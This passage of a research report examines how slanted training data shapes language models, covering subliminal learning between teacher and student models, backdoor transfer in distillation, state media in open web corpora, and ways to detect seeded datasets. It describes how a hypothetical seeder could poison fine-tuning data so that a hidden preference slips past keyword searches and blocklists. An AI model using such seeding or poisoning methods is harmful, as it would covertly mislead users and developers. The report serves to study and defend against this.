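The condition seriously restricts a seeder. Suppose someone fine-tunes a popular open model to favour Tarnwick, has it write 10,000 mathematics solutions, and uploads them. If a developer fine-tunes the same open model on those solutions, it might pick up the preference, even if the developer has searched the file for the company's name. A different model probably wouldn't. But a few open models have many derivatives, so matches between teacher and student may not be rare. Companies also routinely train new versions of a model on text from its earlier versions.

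The restriction may not be absolute. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a trait passed between different model families through filtered records of AI agents at work. It also cites evidence that traits can still pass between copies of the same model after the text has been rewritten.

### Animals, actors and politicians

The reproduction most relevant to narratives is *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (September 2026). In it, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the number experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-4B and Ministral-8B, keeping the animals and adding actors and politicians. For each model, they also trained a control student on numbers written by a copy of that model with no special instruction.

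Politicians produced a significantly stronger effect than animals. In the most striking example, the Qwen control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student whose teacher was instructed to love Trump named him in about 78%. Actors also produced a somewhat larger effect than animals, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The comparison uses odds ratios, which divide one student's odds of naming the target by the control student's odds. The ratio for Trump is in the thousands, largely because the control student almost never named him. Part of the difference between politicians and animals may therefore come from how rarely the model names politicians to begin with. The researchers suggest instead that models represent politically charged figures more distinctively, which could make a preference for them easier to transmit.

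Training with slanted teachers also made Qwen less likely to refuse to name a favourite politician, which it had done about 20–25% of the time. But when the questions were about animals, the proportion of usable answers fell from about 99% to about 50%, so the training had damaged the model's ability to give a plain reply.

Other effects were weaker or reversed. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers when their teachers favored those animals. Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral almost none. When the teachers wrote chess moves instead of numbers, preferences still passed to the students, but generally less strongly. The researchers expected shorter numbers to carry less signal, but single digits transmitted preferences better than three-digit numbers.

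The reproduction left out one of Cloud and colleagues' controls, in which students were trained on numbers from teachers with a different favourite. That control would have shown whether students learn to favour one particular politician, or whether instructions to love any politician have a similar effect. Naming a favourite is also much simpler than giving a one-sided account of a war, and neither study tested whether such an account can pass through unrelated text.

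### How fragile is the effect?

Much of the evidence from open-weight models comes from fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that saves computing resources by training a small adapter instead of all the model's weights. The adapter's capacity depends on a number called its rank. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the number experiment at many ranks. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

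The effect also depended on the system prompt. By default, Qwen models receive a short prompt that gives their name and maker. The table shows how often Qwen students named wolves after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher with that default prompt. The original model named wolves 8.9% of the time.

| System prompt during testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
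| Same as in training | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 10.7% |

The preference was largely tied to the word "Qwen" in the prompt. When the researchers switched the adapter off at that word and left it on everywhere else, little of the effect remained. This makes subliminal learning unreliable for a seeder, who can't control how other people fine-tune or prompt their models. But default prompts are common, so the prompts used in training and in use may sometimes match by chance.

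The best rank varied between animals in these results, but van der Weijden and colleagues used only rank 8 in their reproduction, so Ministral, which showed no effect there, might still respond at another rank. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1 in their own tests.

"Artifact" may be too strong a word for the whole phenomenon. The digit-recognition experiment did not involve a language model adapter, and the theorem applies to neural networks in general. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can check whether the large effects in GPT-4.1 nano depend on similar settings. A small pull towards the teacher could be common even if a large change in behaviour requires particular conditions.

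The strength of the teacher's trait seems to matter too. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) pushed two teacher models towards unwanted behaviour to different degrees and trained student models only on harmless text. With Llama-2, the behaviour began to transfer sharply once the push passed a threshold.

Backdoors may transfer less readily than preferences or knowledge. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes teachers that learned almost perfectly to refuse requests containing a trigger. Their students refused about as rarely as the original models. But when a teacher had trained on questions from GPQA, a science benchmark, every student's GPQA score improved, even if the student had trained only on number sequences. This may be because a backdoor barely affects a teacher's output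 when the trigger is absent, so students can learn little about it from ordinary text.

### How a preference builds up

Liu and colleagues explain subliminal learning as a gradual drift in one direction. They start by measuring how much more probable a response is when the model has the biased instruction:

G = log P(response | biased instruction) − average of log P(response | neutral instruction)

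The average covers several neutral instructions, and all the probabilities also depend on the question. The researchers call G the preference gap. A single sequence of numbers may have a positive or negative gap, but the average gap is positive whenever the biased instruction changes what the teacher writes, because text written under that instruction is, on average, more probable under it than under the neutral ones.

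A student that starts from the same model assigns the same probabilities, so training it on responses with positive gaps tends to move it towards the state that the biased instruction would have produced. Each example has a very small effect, and much of that is noise. The preference appears in the student's answers only if the small shifts towards it accumulate faster than the noise.

The measurements support this account. The correlation between an example's gap and the resulting movement was only 0.05 to 0.27 for single training steps, but it rose to between 0.77 and 0.85 when the researchers grouped the examples by gap and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps. Groups with larger gaps also produced stronger owl preferences in Qwen, but the pattern was much weaker in Llama. Transfer between different models was substantially weaker, which fits the theory, since another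 model may not assign the same probabilities to the teacher's text.

Adding a penalty during training whenever the student drifted too far along the measured direction reduced malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. However, a developer can measure the direction only if they already know which trait to look for.

### Did DeepSeek's censorship reach a finance model?

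The company CTGT tested the concern about Chinese models in July 2026. It had DeepSeek V4 Flash write training data for financial reasoning and trained another model on that data. It then compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that didn't mention China. Models from four American companies judged the answers.

Albergotti reports that the student did not inherit the censorship. When asked about Uyghur detention camps, the DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence they existed. The student answered that evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

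Albergotti presents the finding as undercutting fears that Chinese models will spread Chinese political ideas, but the choice of student limits what it can show. The company identifies the student as GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a post under the username cgorlla. Because the teacher and student came from different model families, Cloud and colleagues' results suggest there would be little or no subliminal transfer. A student built on an earlier DeepSeek model would have been a harder test.

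The training data was also about finance. If DeepSeek had written answers about Chinese history, the student could have learned the official account by imitating them. CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells distilled models, though it says the ones it ships to customers don't use Chinese models.

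The result is still useful for developers who plan to train a model from another family on a Chinese model's text about a technical subject. It is much less reassuring for a company that fine-tunes the Chinese weights themselves, as Cursor did with Kimi, because the company starts with any slant already in those weights.

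## How much state-directed text is in open corpora, and does it change models' answers?

DeepSeek and Kimi sometimes repeat official Chinese positions, and their developers may have trained them to do so. Models made elsewhere could pick up the same positions from web text that the Chinese state wrote or directed, even if their developers didn't intend it. Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this possibility in six connected studies in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026).

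The researchers searched an open corpus for state-directed text, looked for traces of it in commercial models, and trained a model on it to see how its answers changed. They then compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English, first with their own questions and later with questions from real users. Finally, they checked whether the pattern held in 37 other countries.

Only the training experiment changes a model's training data, so only it can show that state text causes a slant. The comparisons between Chinese and English show that the language of a question changes the answer, but not why. The corpus search and the test for traces are evidence that the text is present, and the comparison of countries shows a correlation. The researchers accept that none of the six studies is decisive, but argue that state control of the media best explains all the results together.

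The researchers use the term "state-coordinated media" for news text that a government has scripted or curated, or has ordered newspapers to print. They avoid "propaganda" because people often use that word to attack media they oppose.

### Chinese state text in an open corpus

The researchers began with two collections of text shaped by the Chinese state. One contains 530,694 articles, published in party and commercial newspapers from 2012 to 2022, that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought and carries officially approved content.

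They compared these articles with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl. They looked at sequences of five consecutive words and scored each pair of documents by cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

In the usual version of this measure, aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times sequence i appears in the first and second documents. A score of 0 means the documents share no five-word sequence, and identical documents score 1. The researchers treated 0.2 or more as a match. To check this threshold, two assistants read a sample of pairs. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 85.6% involved copying from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 94.8% did.

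Over 3.1 million CulturaX documents matched, or 1.64%. Among documents with keywords for Chinese leaders and institutions, the rate was between 3.28% and 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather stayed close to the overall rate.

Most of the matched documents typically share only a passage or some standard phrases with a state article, and many are web pages that combine several unrelated items. Only 12.2% came from a known government or news website. The ten domains with the most matches supplied about 21,000 documents, and three of them belong to a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Waight and colleagues think that official wording has mostly spread across the Chinese internet as the standard way to write about certain subjects. If so, a developer who blocked every state news site would remove only a small part of that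 wording.

The paper reports that the 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's domain. This comparison somewhat understates Wikipedia's presence, because it counts state text on any site but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own domain. Deduplication may also have removed some Wikipedia pages and kept copies of them on other sites. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text by the same method they used for state text, 0.13% of documents matched, so state text was about 12 times as common.

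The researchers believe that 1.64% is an underestimate, since their two collections capture only some of the ways the state intervenes. Censorship also leaves no phrases to search for. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) describes a 2021 study by Yang and Roberts that showed its possible effect. They trained word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as numbers, on Baidu Baike, a heavily censored Chinese encyclopedia. Democracy and elections had more negative associations in these embeddings than in those trained on Chinese Wikipedia, which is uncensored but blocked in China.

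### Traces in commercial models

Anyone can search CulturaX, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the training data behind ChatGPT and Claude. Waight and colleagues therefore tested whether these companies' models had memorised state text.

1. They used lasso regression, a statistical method that picks out the features that best separate two groups, to find the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most characteristic of state-coordinated media. They found a similar number characteristic of other Chinese web text.
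2. They gave the first ten words of each phrase to five GPT and Claude models, with the settings chosen to produce the most probable continuation.
3. They measured how many characters they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's continuation into the real ending, and divided this by the length of the longer text. A result below 0.4 counted as memorised.

The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, rates at least as high as those for the other web phrases. The state phrases were also less predictable, as measured by entropy, so the models weren't completing them just because they were easy to guess.

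These percentages don't measure how much state media the companies trained on, because the researchers chose distinctive, often-repeated phrases, which models memorise most readily. Many of the phrases are political formulas, such as a string of slogans about the "four consciousnesses" and "two upholds". A model could learn these from any website that repeats them. To test whether the models had trained on the articles themselves, the researchers also tried random three-sentence passages from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed. The models reproduced some of these too, which is better evidence that whole articles were in the training data.

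### Training a model on scripted news

For the causal test, Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, a Meta model whose original training included very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on Chinese documents in three separate versions of the experiment:

- news articles that the government had scripted;
- other state-controlled news, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length;
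- ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length from CulturaX, with no match to state-coordinated media.

Each version used up to 64,000 documents, and the researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400. They fine-tuned every copy on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions. They asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a model that had received only the English fine-tuning, and chose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government.

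After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, compared with about 50% if there were no difference between the models. Training on any of the three collections, even ordinary web pages, raised the figure, so some of the change comes from additional Chinese text in general. Scripted articles had a stronger effect than other state-controlled news on the same topics, which suggests that the scripting itself matters.

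The percentage counts a slightly more favorable answer the same as a complete reversal. One example from the end of training shows a reversal. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages answered yes. The one trained on non-scripted state news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

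The slant also appeared when the researchers asked their questions in other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean. In that order, the three writing systems share progressively fewer tokens with the simplified Chinese of the training articles. Answers in English also showed some slant.

The experiment favoured the state text in several ways. Llama 2 had been trained on little other Chinese text, and the articles came late in its training, when they probably had more influence on the weights. Only English fine-tuning followed, whereas commercial developers do far more post-training. CulturaX contains nearly 500 times as many matched documents as the 6,400 in the experiment, but they are scattered among 186 million other Chinese documents. As in the experiments with false facts, the number of documents that was enough in extra training does not show how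 many would be enough in a full pretraining corpus.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If a model relies more on Chinese text when answering in Chinese, state-coordinated media should affect its Chinese answers more than its English ones. Waight and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer was originally in Chinese, then chose the one that reflected better on the subject of the question.

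For 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8% of the time, not significantly different from chance. The model's answers in Chinese therefore weren't simply more favorable to every country.

The researchers repeated the test with more questions and models, using language models as judges. The larger models showed a bigger difference between languages. The judge preferred the Chinese-language answer about China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, and in 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

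Only the language changed, so it must have caused the difference in the answers, but this doesn't show that state media was responsible. People who write in Chinese may be more positive about China without government direction, and censors may have removed critical text that would have balanced what they wrote. A company's post-training may also work differently in Chinese. Ordinary national pride less easily explains the results for Russia and North Korea, though scripted news and censorship could each explain them.

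To see whether users would encounter the slant, the researchers tested the models on questions that people had asked. They took 822 prompts mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and another 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models were again more favourable in Chinese.

An estimated 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat opened with a request about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 such conversations, 46 users wanted the chatbot to write something, often a school essay or a document for work, and 29 wanted information or an opinion. A slanted answer may therefore reach people who read the essay or document but never used the chatbot.

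A developer's choices may matter even more than the language. DeepSeek-R1 gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o did for 99% of the researchers' questions. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of DeepSeek's training data from the effects of its later training or Chinese regulation.

The slant also seems narrower than a general adoption of Chinese views. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that language models' answers to surveys about values leaned towards American ones, and that using a Chinese-made model or asking in Chinese reduced this lean only slightly. A model can therefore praise Chinese institutions more when asked in Chinese while its answers about personal values still resemble American ones.

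### Thirty-seven other countries

In the last study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, so that one government has an unusually large influence on text in that language. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet about 134 questions per country, in the national language and in English. They measured media control with the World Press Freedom Index from Reporters Without Borders.

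The less press freedom a country had, the more the models tended to favour its government when answering in the national language rather than in English. Where the press was freest, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or slightly less favourable in the national language. The pattern mostly held when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese. It did not appear when they asked about China and the United States in the same 37 languages, so it seems specific to the country where the language is spoken.

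This is still a correlation across a fairly small number of countries. Countries with little press freedom also differ from others in wealth, the amount of text in their languages, and what their citizens can safely publish. The researchers did not measure how much state text from each country was in the models' training data. They found a related effect in a smaller test on vaccination schedules, which suggests that health authorities can also influence models through the text they publish, especially in languages that few other countries use.

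The GPT and Claude models in the paper date from before 2025. Waight and colleagues report that their results for memorised phrases, Chinese questions and the 37 countries were replicated in the newest models available at publication. They warn that developers could eliminate the difference between languages without removing the state's influence, for example by translating every question into English internally.

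They also believe the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. The scripts were meant for newspaper readers, and many predate ChatGPT. This slant doesn't meet the definition of narrative seeding, although governments that learn of it have more reason to try seeding in future.

### State media in 114 languages

Waight and colleagues examined one country's text in detail. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li and colleagues count state media from many governments and include public broadcasters such as the BBC. Their dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles in 114 languages, extracted from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open corpora built from Common Crawl. FineWeb covers English text from mid-2013 to mid-2025, and FineWeb-2 covers other languages up to mid-2024.

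The researchers took a list of outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that assesses each outlet's funding, ownership and editorial control. They found the outlets' web addresses and extracted every page from those domains. They then classified each outlet as controlled or independent, according to whether the government controls what it publishes.

State media supply a large share of the text in some languages that have few web pages. The table gives the ten languages that best show the range.

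| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | Share from state media | Controlled outlets' share of state media pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 586,000 | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 1.6 million | 6.8% | 85.1% |
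| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

A language can have a high share of state media without a high share of controlled media, as Norwegian and Hausa do. None of the Uyghur pages came from an outlet classed as independent, and the outlets behind the remaining 41.5% had no classification. The Uyghur share amounts to only about 30,000 pages. In such a small corpus, a single active publisher can supply a substantial part of a model's training text in the language.

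The 0.2% for Chinese and the 1.64% in CulturaX measure different things. Li and colleagues counted pages on state outlets' own domains, whereas Waight and colleagues searched for state phrasing wherever it appeared. Counting only the matched CulturaX documents on known government or news websites lowers the share to about 0.2% (1.64% × 12.2%). The close agreement is partly luck, since the corpora and lists of websites differ, but it suggests that counting domains misses most of the official wording in Chinese web text.

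All state media together made up 0.36% of English pages in 2013, about 0.6% in early 2017 and 0.19% by mid-2025. Over that period, the controlled outlets' share of those pages rose from 39% to 93%. That share jumped twice. In late 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent ones held steady. After mid-2024 the number of independent pages fell several-fold, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers blocking crawlers.

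Multiplying the size of each crawl by these percentages gives rough estimates of 300,000 controlled and 470,000 independent pages in the first crawl, and 350,000 controlled and 20,000 independent pages in the last.

Li and colleagues applied State Media Monitor's 2025 labels to every year, which affects these figures. The database had just reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which includes Voice of America, from independent to controlled. As a result, the United States counts as the largest source of controlled English pages, with about 9.2 million to Russia's 8.3 million. Under the 2022 labels, which predate that change, the controlled share still rises over time, from 33% to 82%.

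The total of 118 million also counts an article again each time a new crawl collected it. Counting each web address once leaves 58 million articles. Most of the repetition is in English, where 79 million copies represent 21 million articles. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates only within each crawl, because models trained on a fully deduplicated version performed worse. A developer who uses all of FineWeb would therefore train on the average English state media article nearly four times.

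These shares are percentages of all web pages, including shops, recipes and sports results. Li and colleagues point out that a comparison with news alone would be more informative, but they didn't calculate one. State media's share of pages about a specific topic, such as a border dispute, may be large even if its share of the whole web is small.

A case study of Russia and Ukraine analysed 215,984 English articles from state-controlled Russian outlets and 4,066 from state-controlled Ukrainian ones, using language models to extract factual statements and sort them into 1,476 topics. More than 1,100 of the topics contained only Russian statements. On most topics about Crimea, Russian outlets supplied between 95% and 99% of the statements. Russian articles typically said the peninsula had "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian ones described an annexation.

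The imbalance is much smaller in the countries' own languages, with 31,000 Russian articles and 17,951 Ukrainian ones. These figures cover only state outlets and leave out the many private newspapers that reported on Crimea in English. A model using the whole corpus would be trained on far more text that contradicts the Russian account than the Ukrainian state's 4,066 articles.

In a retrieval experiment by Li and colleagues, models' answers about disputed territories differed most between languages when each question came with English-language state media from one claimant. Li and colleagues did not train a model on any state-directed text.

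### Pravda, RT and the pages that arrived empty

State outlets usually publish under their own names, but some operations present a government's claims through websites that look independent. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, audited several such operations in *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026). It searched Common Crawl for the operations' pages and then tested whether a large model could reproduce the text.

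The Pravda network has used AI tools to publish millions of pro-Kremlin items. Earlier investigations mainly concerned chatbots that found the network's pages through search, and whether these chatbots often repeat its claims is disputed. DFRLab looked at training data instead. Common Crawl had archived 37 articles from the network's English site by November 2024 and about 40,000 by November 2025. The site gives crawlers a full list of its pages, which makes it easy to archive. The total number of pages on the site grew much faster than the number archived.

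Forty thousand pages is still a small amount of text compared with the 8.3 million pages from openly state-run Russian outlets in English FineWeb. The comparison is rough, because the FineWeb count includes repeated captures and the network's count comes from before any filtering. The network's pages may matter more for narrow claims that few other websites discuss.

To test for memorised text, DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with no assistant training. It gave the model an article's opening sentence and checked whether the continuation matched the original. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the network's articles existed, so the test couldn't show whether models learn from them.

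DFRLab therefore tested older material from other operations. The results varied a great deal:

| Source | What Common Crawl had | Result with Llama 3.1 405B Base |
|---|---|---|
| RT article on alleged US biological laboratories in Ukraine, January 2023 | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | Not reproduced |
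| Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms' websites | Empty pages in the samples checked | Not reproduced |
| Press releases on Glassbridge-linked sites | Readable text | Some reproduced almost word for word |

Glassbridge's articles, like the advertisements in Graf and colleagues' tests, failed to get through because their text appears only after a browser runs the page's code. Press releases on the same sites don't depend on this code, and the model reproduced one that promoted a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary on the Iraq War. The model could also complete PR firms' phone numbers and web addresses, which suggests that Meta's filters had let through text of little value.

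The RT result is strong evidence that the article, or a copy of it, was in the training data. It doesn't show that the model presents the claim about laboratories as true when someone asks about it, because DFRLab tested only how the model continued the text. A model can memorise an article and also learn from other pages that it is false.

DFRLab interprets the Doppelgänger result as showing that a page in Common Crawl doesn't always reach a model's training data. That is generally true, since Meta runs its own deduplication and quality filters, but the result doesn't prove that Meta removed these pages. Models memorise only a small part of their training text and are more likely to memorise text that is repeated, so a page that appeared once could easily have been in the data without this test detecting it.

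DFRLab warns that the model is roughly two generations old and that nobody can reconstruct a training set from such tests, but its conclusions go further than these caveats allow. It describes training data as already "compromised" and says the network's pages will almost certainly skew future models, citing the finding that 250 documents are enough to poison a model. That experiment planted a trigger that made the model produce gibberish, and the audit did not measure a model's answers before and after training on the network's articles.

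### Corpora that states build for AI

Governments can also publish collections designed for training models, instead of waiting for a crawler to find their text. In China, the most common public reason for doing this is a shortage of good data. Li, Feng and Huang (2025) argue in *Breaking through "data bottleneck" of AI large models* that Chinese corpora are too few and too low in quality for the country's developers, and propose a national platform to supply them.

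Several state-backed institutions have started building such collections. On 17 July 2026, the National Science Library of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and nearly 100 research institutions unveiled the Aocang S&T Corpus, according to China Daily's *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research* (2026). The state-owned newspaper describes it as a national store of reliable scientific data for AI systems. Scientific data on every major discipline is unlikely to carry a political narrative, but the choice of material on subjects such as history or public health could still favour one account.

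Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in Shenzhen, offers 1.1 terabytes of Chinese text and another terabyte in the languages of countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's international infrastructure programme. Researchers can train or fine-tune models on this text using the laboratory's computing platform, but they can't export it, so others can't copy its rows into new datasets the way they do with data on Hugging Face. Any slant in the text would have to spread through the models trained there, and outsiders would find it harder to check for.

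Plans for public corpora are well ahead of their use, at least among Chinese local governments. *人工智能公共语料库建设、共享与开放* (Wang, He and Zheng, 2026) studies how these governments build and share corpora and concludes that the work is still exploratory. Officials often don't understand what developers need, have little incentive to share data, lack the skills to prepare it, or worry about breaking security rules.

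*人工智能就绪的公共语料库* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), another paper from the same group, calls for public corpora that are easy to find and train on, open to everyone and built with contributions from many people. It also calls for content that is "oriented towards good". Somebody has to decide which content qualifies, and a government could use this requirement to exclude criticism of its policies as well as false medical advice.

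Governments other than China's also support training data. The French Ministry of Culture backed Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain text that the French company Pleias coordinated. Willison reports in *Releasing Common Corpus* that it had 500 billion words at its 2024 release, including 180 billion in English and 110 billion in French. Much of the text came from cultural heritage projects, and the collection included many old newspapers. Such a collection can improve a language's representation without promoting any current government's account, though old newspapers have their own slants.

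*C-VARC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese dataset on values, comes closer to narrative seeding because its researchers say openly that they want to influence how models respond. It contains 257,609 short rules of conduct, organised under 12 core values and 50 derived ones. The researchers intend the rules for testing models and for producing training examples that align models with Chinese values. Several of them work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation or the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

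Researchers tested seven models on five sensitive but non-political themes. On every theme, the models on average chose the option consistent with the rules at least 72% of the time, while five Chinese annotators did so at least 87.5% of the time. These figures don't show how much training on the rules would change a model, or whether it would affect answers about politics.

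## How could a seeded dataset be recognised before training?

Model hubs scan uploads mainly for files that could harm a computer. To find out whether a dataset would slant a model, somebody has to examine its text, and most tests for this work best when the tester already has some idea of what to look for.

### What Hugging Face checks

Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time someone changes a repository and warns visitors if it finds an unsafe file, according to its *Malware Scanning*. It also scans for passwords and access keys uploaded by mistake, and for harmful code in pickle files, a common format for storing models. Security companies check model files too, and Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes the checks by one of them, JFrog.

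In October 2025 the hub added results from VirusTotal, a service that combines many security scanners. In its announcement, VirusTotal (2025) lists data poisoning and hidden backdoors among the risks to AI. But the tools it names examine code and file formats, so they would not flag forty sentences recommending a heat pump.

Hubs could also scan the contents of datasets. Hugging Face's *Experimenting with Automatic PII Detection on the Hub using Presidio* describes a trial of software that finds personal information, such as email addresses, in dataset rows. Slanted answers would be harder to find this way because, unlike email addresses, they have no recognisable form.

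Hugging Face bans intentionally deceptive material, including disinformation, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. But the process described in Hugging Face's *Moderation* starts when a user reports a repository, so somebody has to notice the problem first. GitHub bans false or deceptive content that is likely to harm the public or interfere with civic life. Neither rule clearly covers a dataset of true but one-sided answers.

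People can inspect a dataset in the hub's viewer, which displays 100 rows per page, according to Hugging Face's *Data Studio*. The fictional home-repair dataset would fill 200 pages, with an average of one answer recommending Tarnwick every five pages. A reader who didn't already suspect Tarnwick would probably notice nothing odd on any page.

### Looking for familiar wording

A reviewer can search a dataset for word sequences from known propaganda, as Waight and colleagues did when they compared CulturaX with Chinese state articles. The search finds copied passages whatever website they came from, and the reviewer can check each match by reading the two texts. But it also flags fact-checks that quote the propaganda, and it misses claims that have been reworded or translated.

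A developer who paraphrases pages before searching them will remove the telltale wording but keep the claims, since Graf and colleagues found that most claims about brands survive paraphrasing.

The search also requires a collection of known texts. Researchers have archives of government-scripted news, but presumably nobody has collected paragraphs praising, for example, a heat pump maker.

Near-duplicate detection also misses reworded claims, but it doesn't need an archive, because it compares the documents in a corpus with one another. The pipeline for *TildeOpen LLM* treats a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences have appeared before, and drops a document if more than half of its paragraphs are duplicates. A large group of near-copies on apparently unrelated websites may come from a campaign, but it may equally come from a news agency or a company's press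 release.

Developers generally use deduplication programs to save computing time and improve quality, so they delete the copies the programs find. If they don't first record how many copies there were and which sites carried them, they lose the evidence of a possible campaign.

### Lists of propaganda sites

A developer can block known propaganda sites with little effort, before reading any pages. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tested how much this catches in *SWARM*. They searched four search engines in nine languages for 20 narratives that recur in Russian state media. For each narrative, they wrote a yes-or-no question, such as whether sanctions against Russia mainly harm the European Union. Trained annotators then read 2,183 of the resulting documents and judged that 388 of them (18%) supported the answer "yes".

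The researchers combined four public lists of Russian propaganda sites and found that the combined list missed most of these 388 documents. About 20% of the documents from ordinary news and government sites supported the narrative in question, as did 25% of those from blogs. Lists of sites are even less useful for most post-training datasets, because their rows are questions and answers without web addresses.

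Software that reads the text did better, but it still made many mistakes. The researchers measured it with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the software's flags that were correct, and recall is the share of supporting documents that it flagged. The best of four language models scored 0.73, while classifiers that the researchers trained on the annotated documents scored only about 0.5. The smaller language models flagged too many documents because they misclassified articles about a narrative as endorsing it.

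People find this distinction difficult too. Two annotators reading the same document disagreed 16% of the time. They disagreed less about concrete claims, such as whether the Ukrainian army has Nazi ideology (5%), than about matters of interpretation, such as whether Western media censor important information (24%).

Even a perfect reader could identify only a document's viewpoint, not whether a state directed it. Many people believe, without prompting from Moscow, that sanctions hurt Europe, and their articles get the same label as a state-directed one. A developer who removes every document that supports a narrative will also remove sincere opinions.

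### Comparing a dataset with a reference

A tester can also check whether a dataset treats a person, country or company differently from the way similar datasets do. Suppose 100 of the 20,000 answers in the home-repair dataset are about heat pumps, and 40 of those recommend Tarnwick. These slanted answers are only 0.2% of the dataset but 40% of its heat-pump answers. In a reference dataset of similar advice, only 2% of heat-pump answers recommend Tarnwick.

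This test can find a slant in wording that nobody has seen before, but it is hard to know which names to check. If a tester checks 5,000 companies and flags any difference that would arise by chance 1% of the time, about 50 companies will be flagged by chance alone. Narrower questions also leave fewer rows to compare, which makes real differences harder to detect.

The choice of reference also affects the result. Chen and colleagues found that training on Alpaca alone moved a model's political answers somewhat to the left, so a dataset that differs from Alpaca might be the more balanced of the two. A real difference can also have an innocent cause. For example, the people who wrote the home-repair answers may live in a country where Tarnwick has most of the market.

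Style may provide further clues. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) compares documents from an influence campaign with mainstream press articles for vagueness, sentiment and how well they cite sources. It also looks for evidence that language models wrote the campaign's texts. These features might help a developer pick out suspicious news pages, but they are less useful for post-training data, because much of it is openly generated by language models and a short answer about a leaking tap normally cites no sources.

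### Upstream sources and uploaders

A record of a dataset's sources can reveal seeding that isn't obvious from its rows. Once someone finds that an older dataset is seeded, a lineage graph shows which later datasets drew on it and need checking. But the graph misses concealed sources and doesn't flag a seeded dataset that is entirely new.

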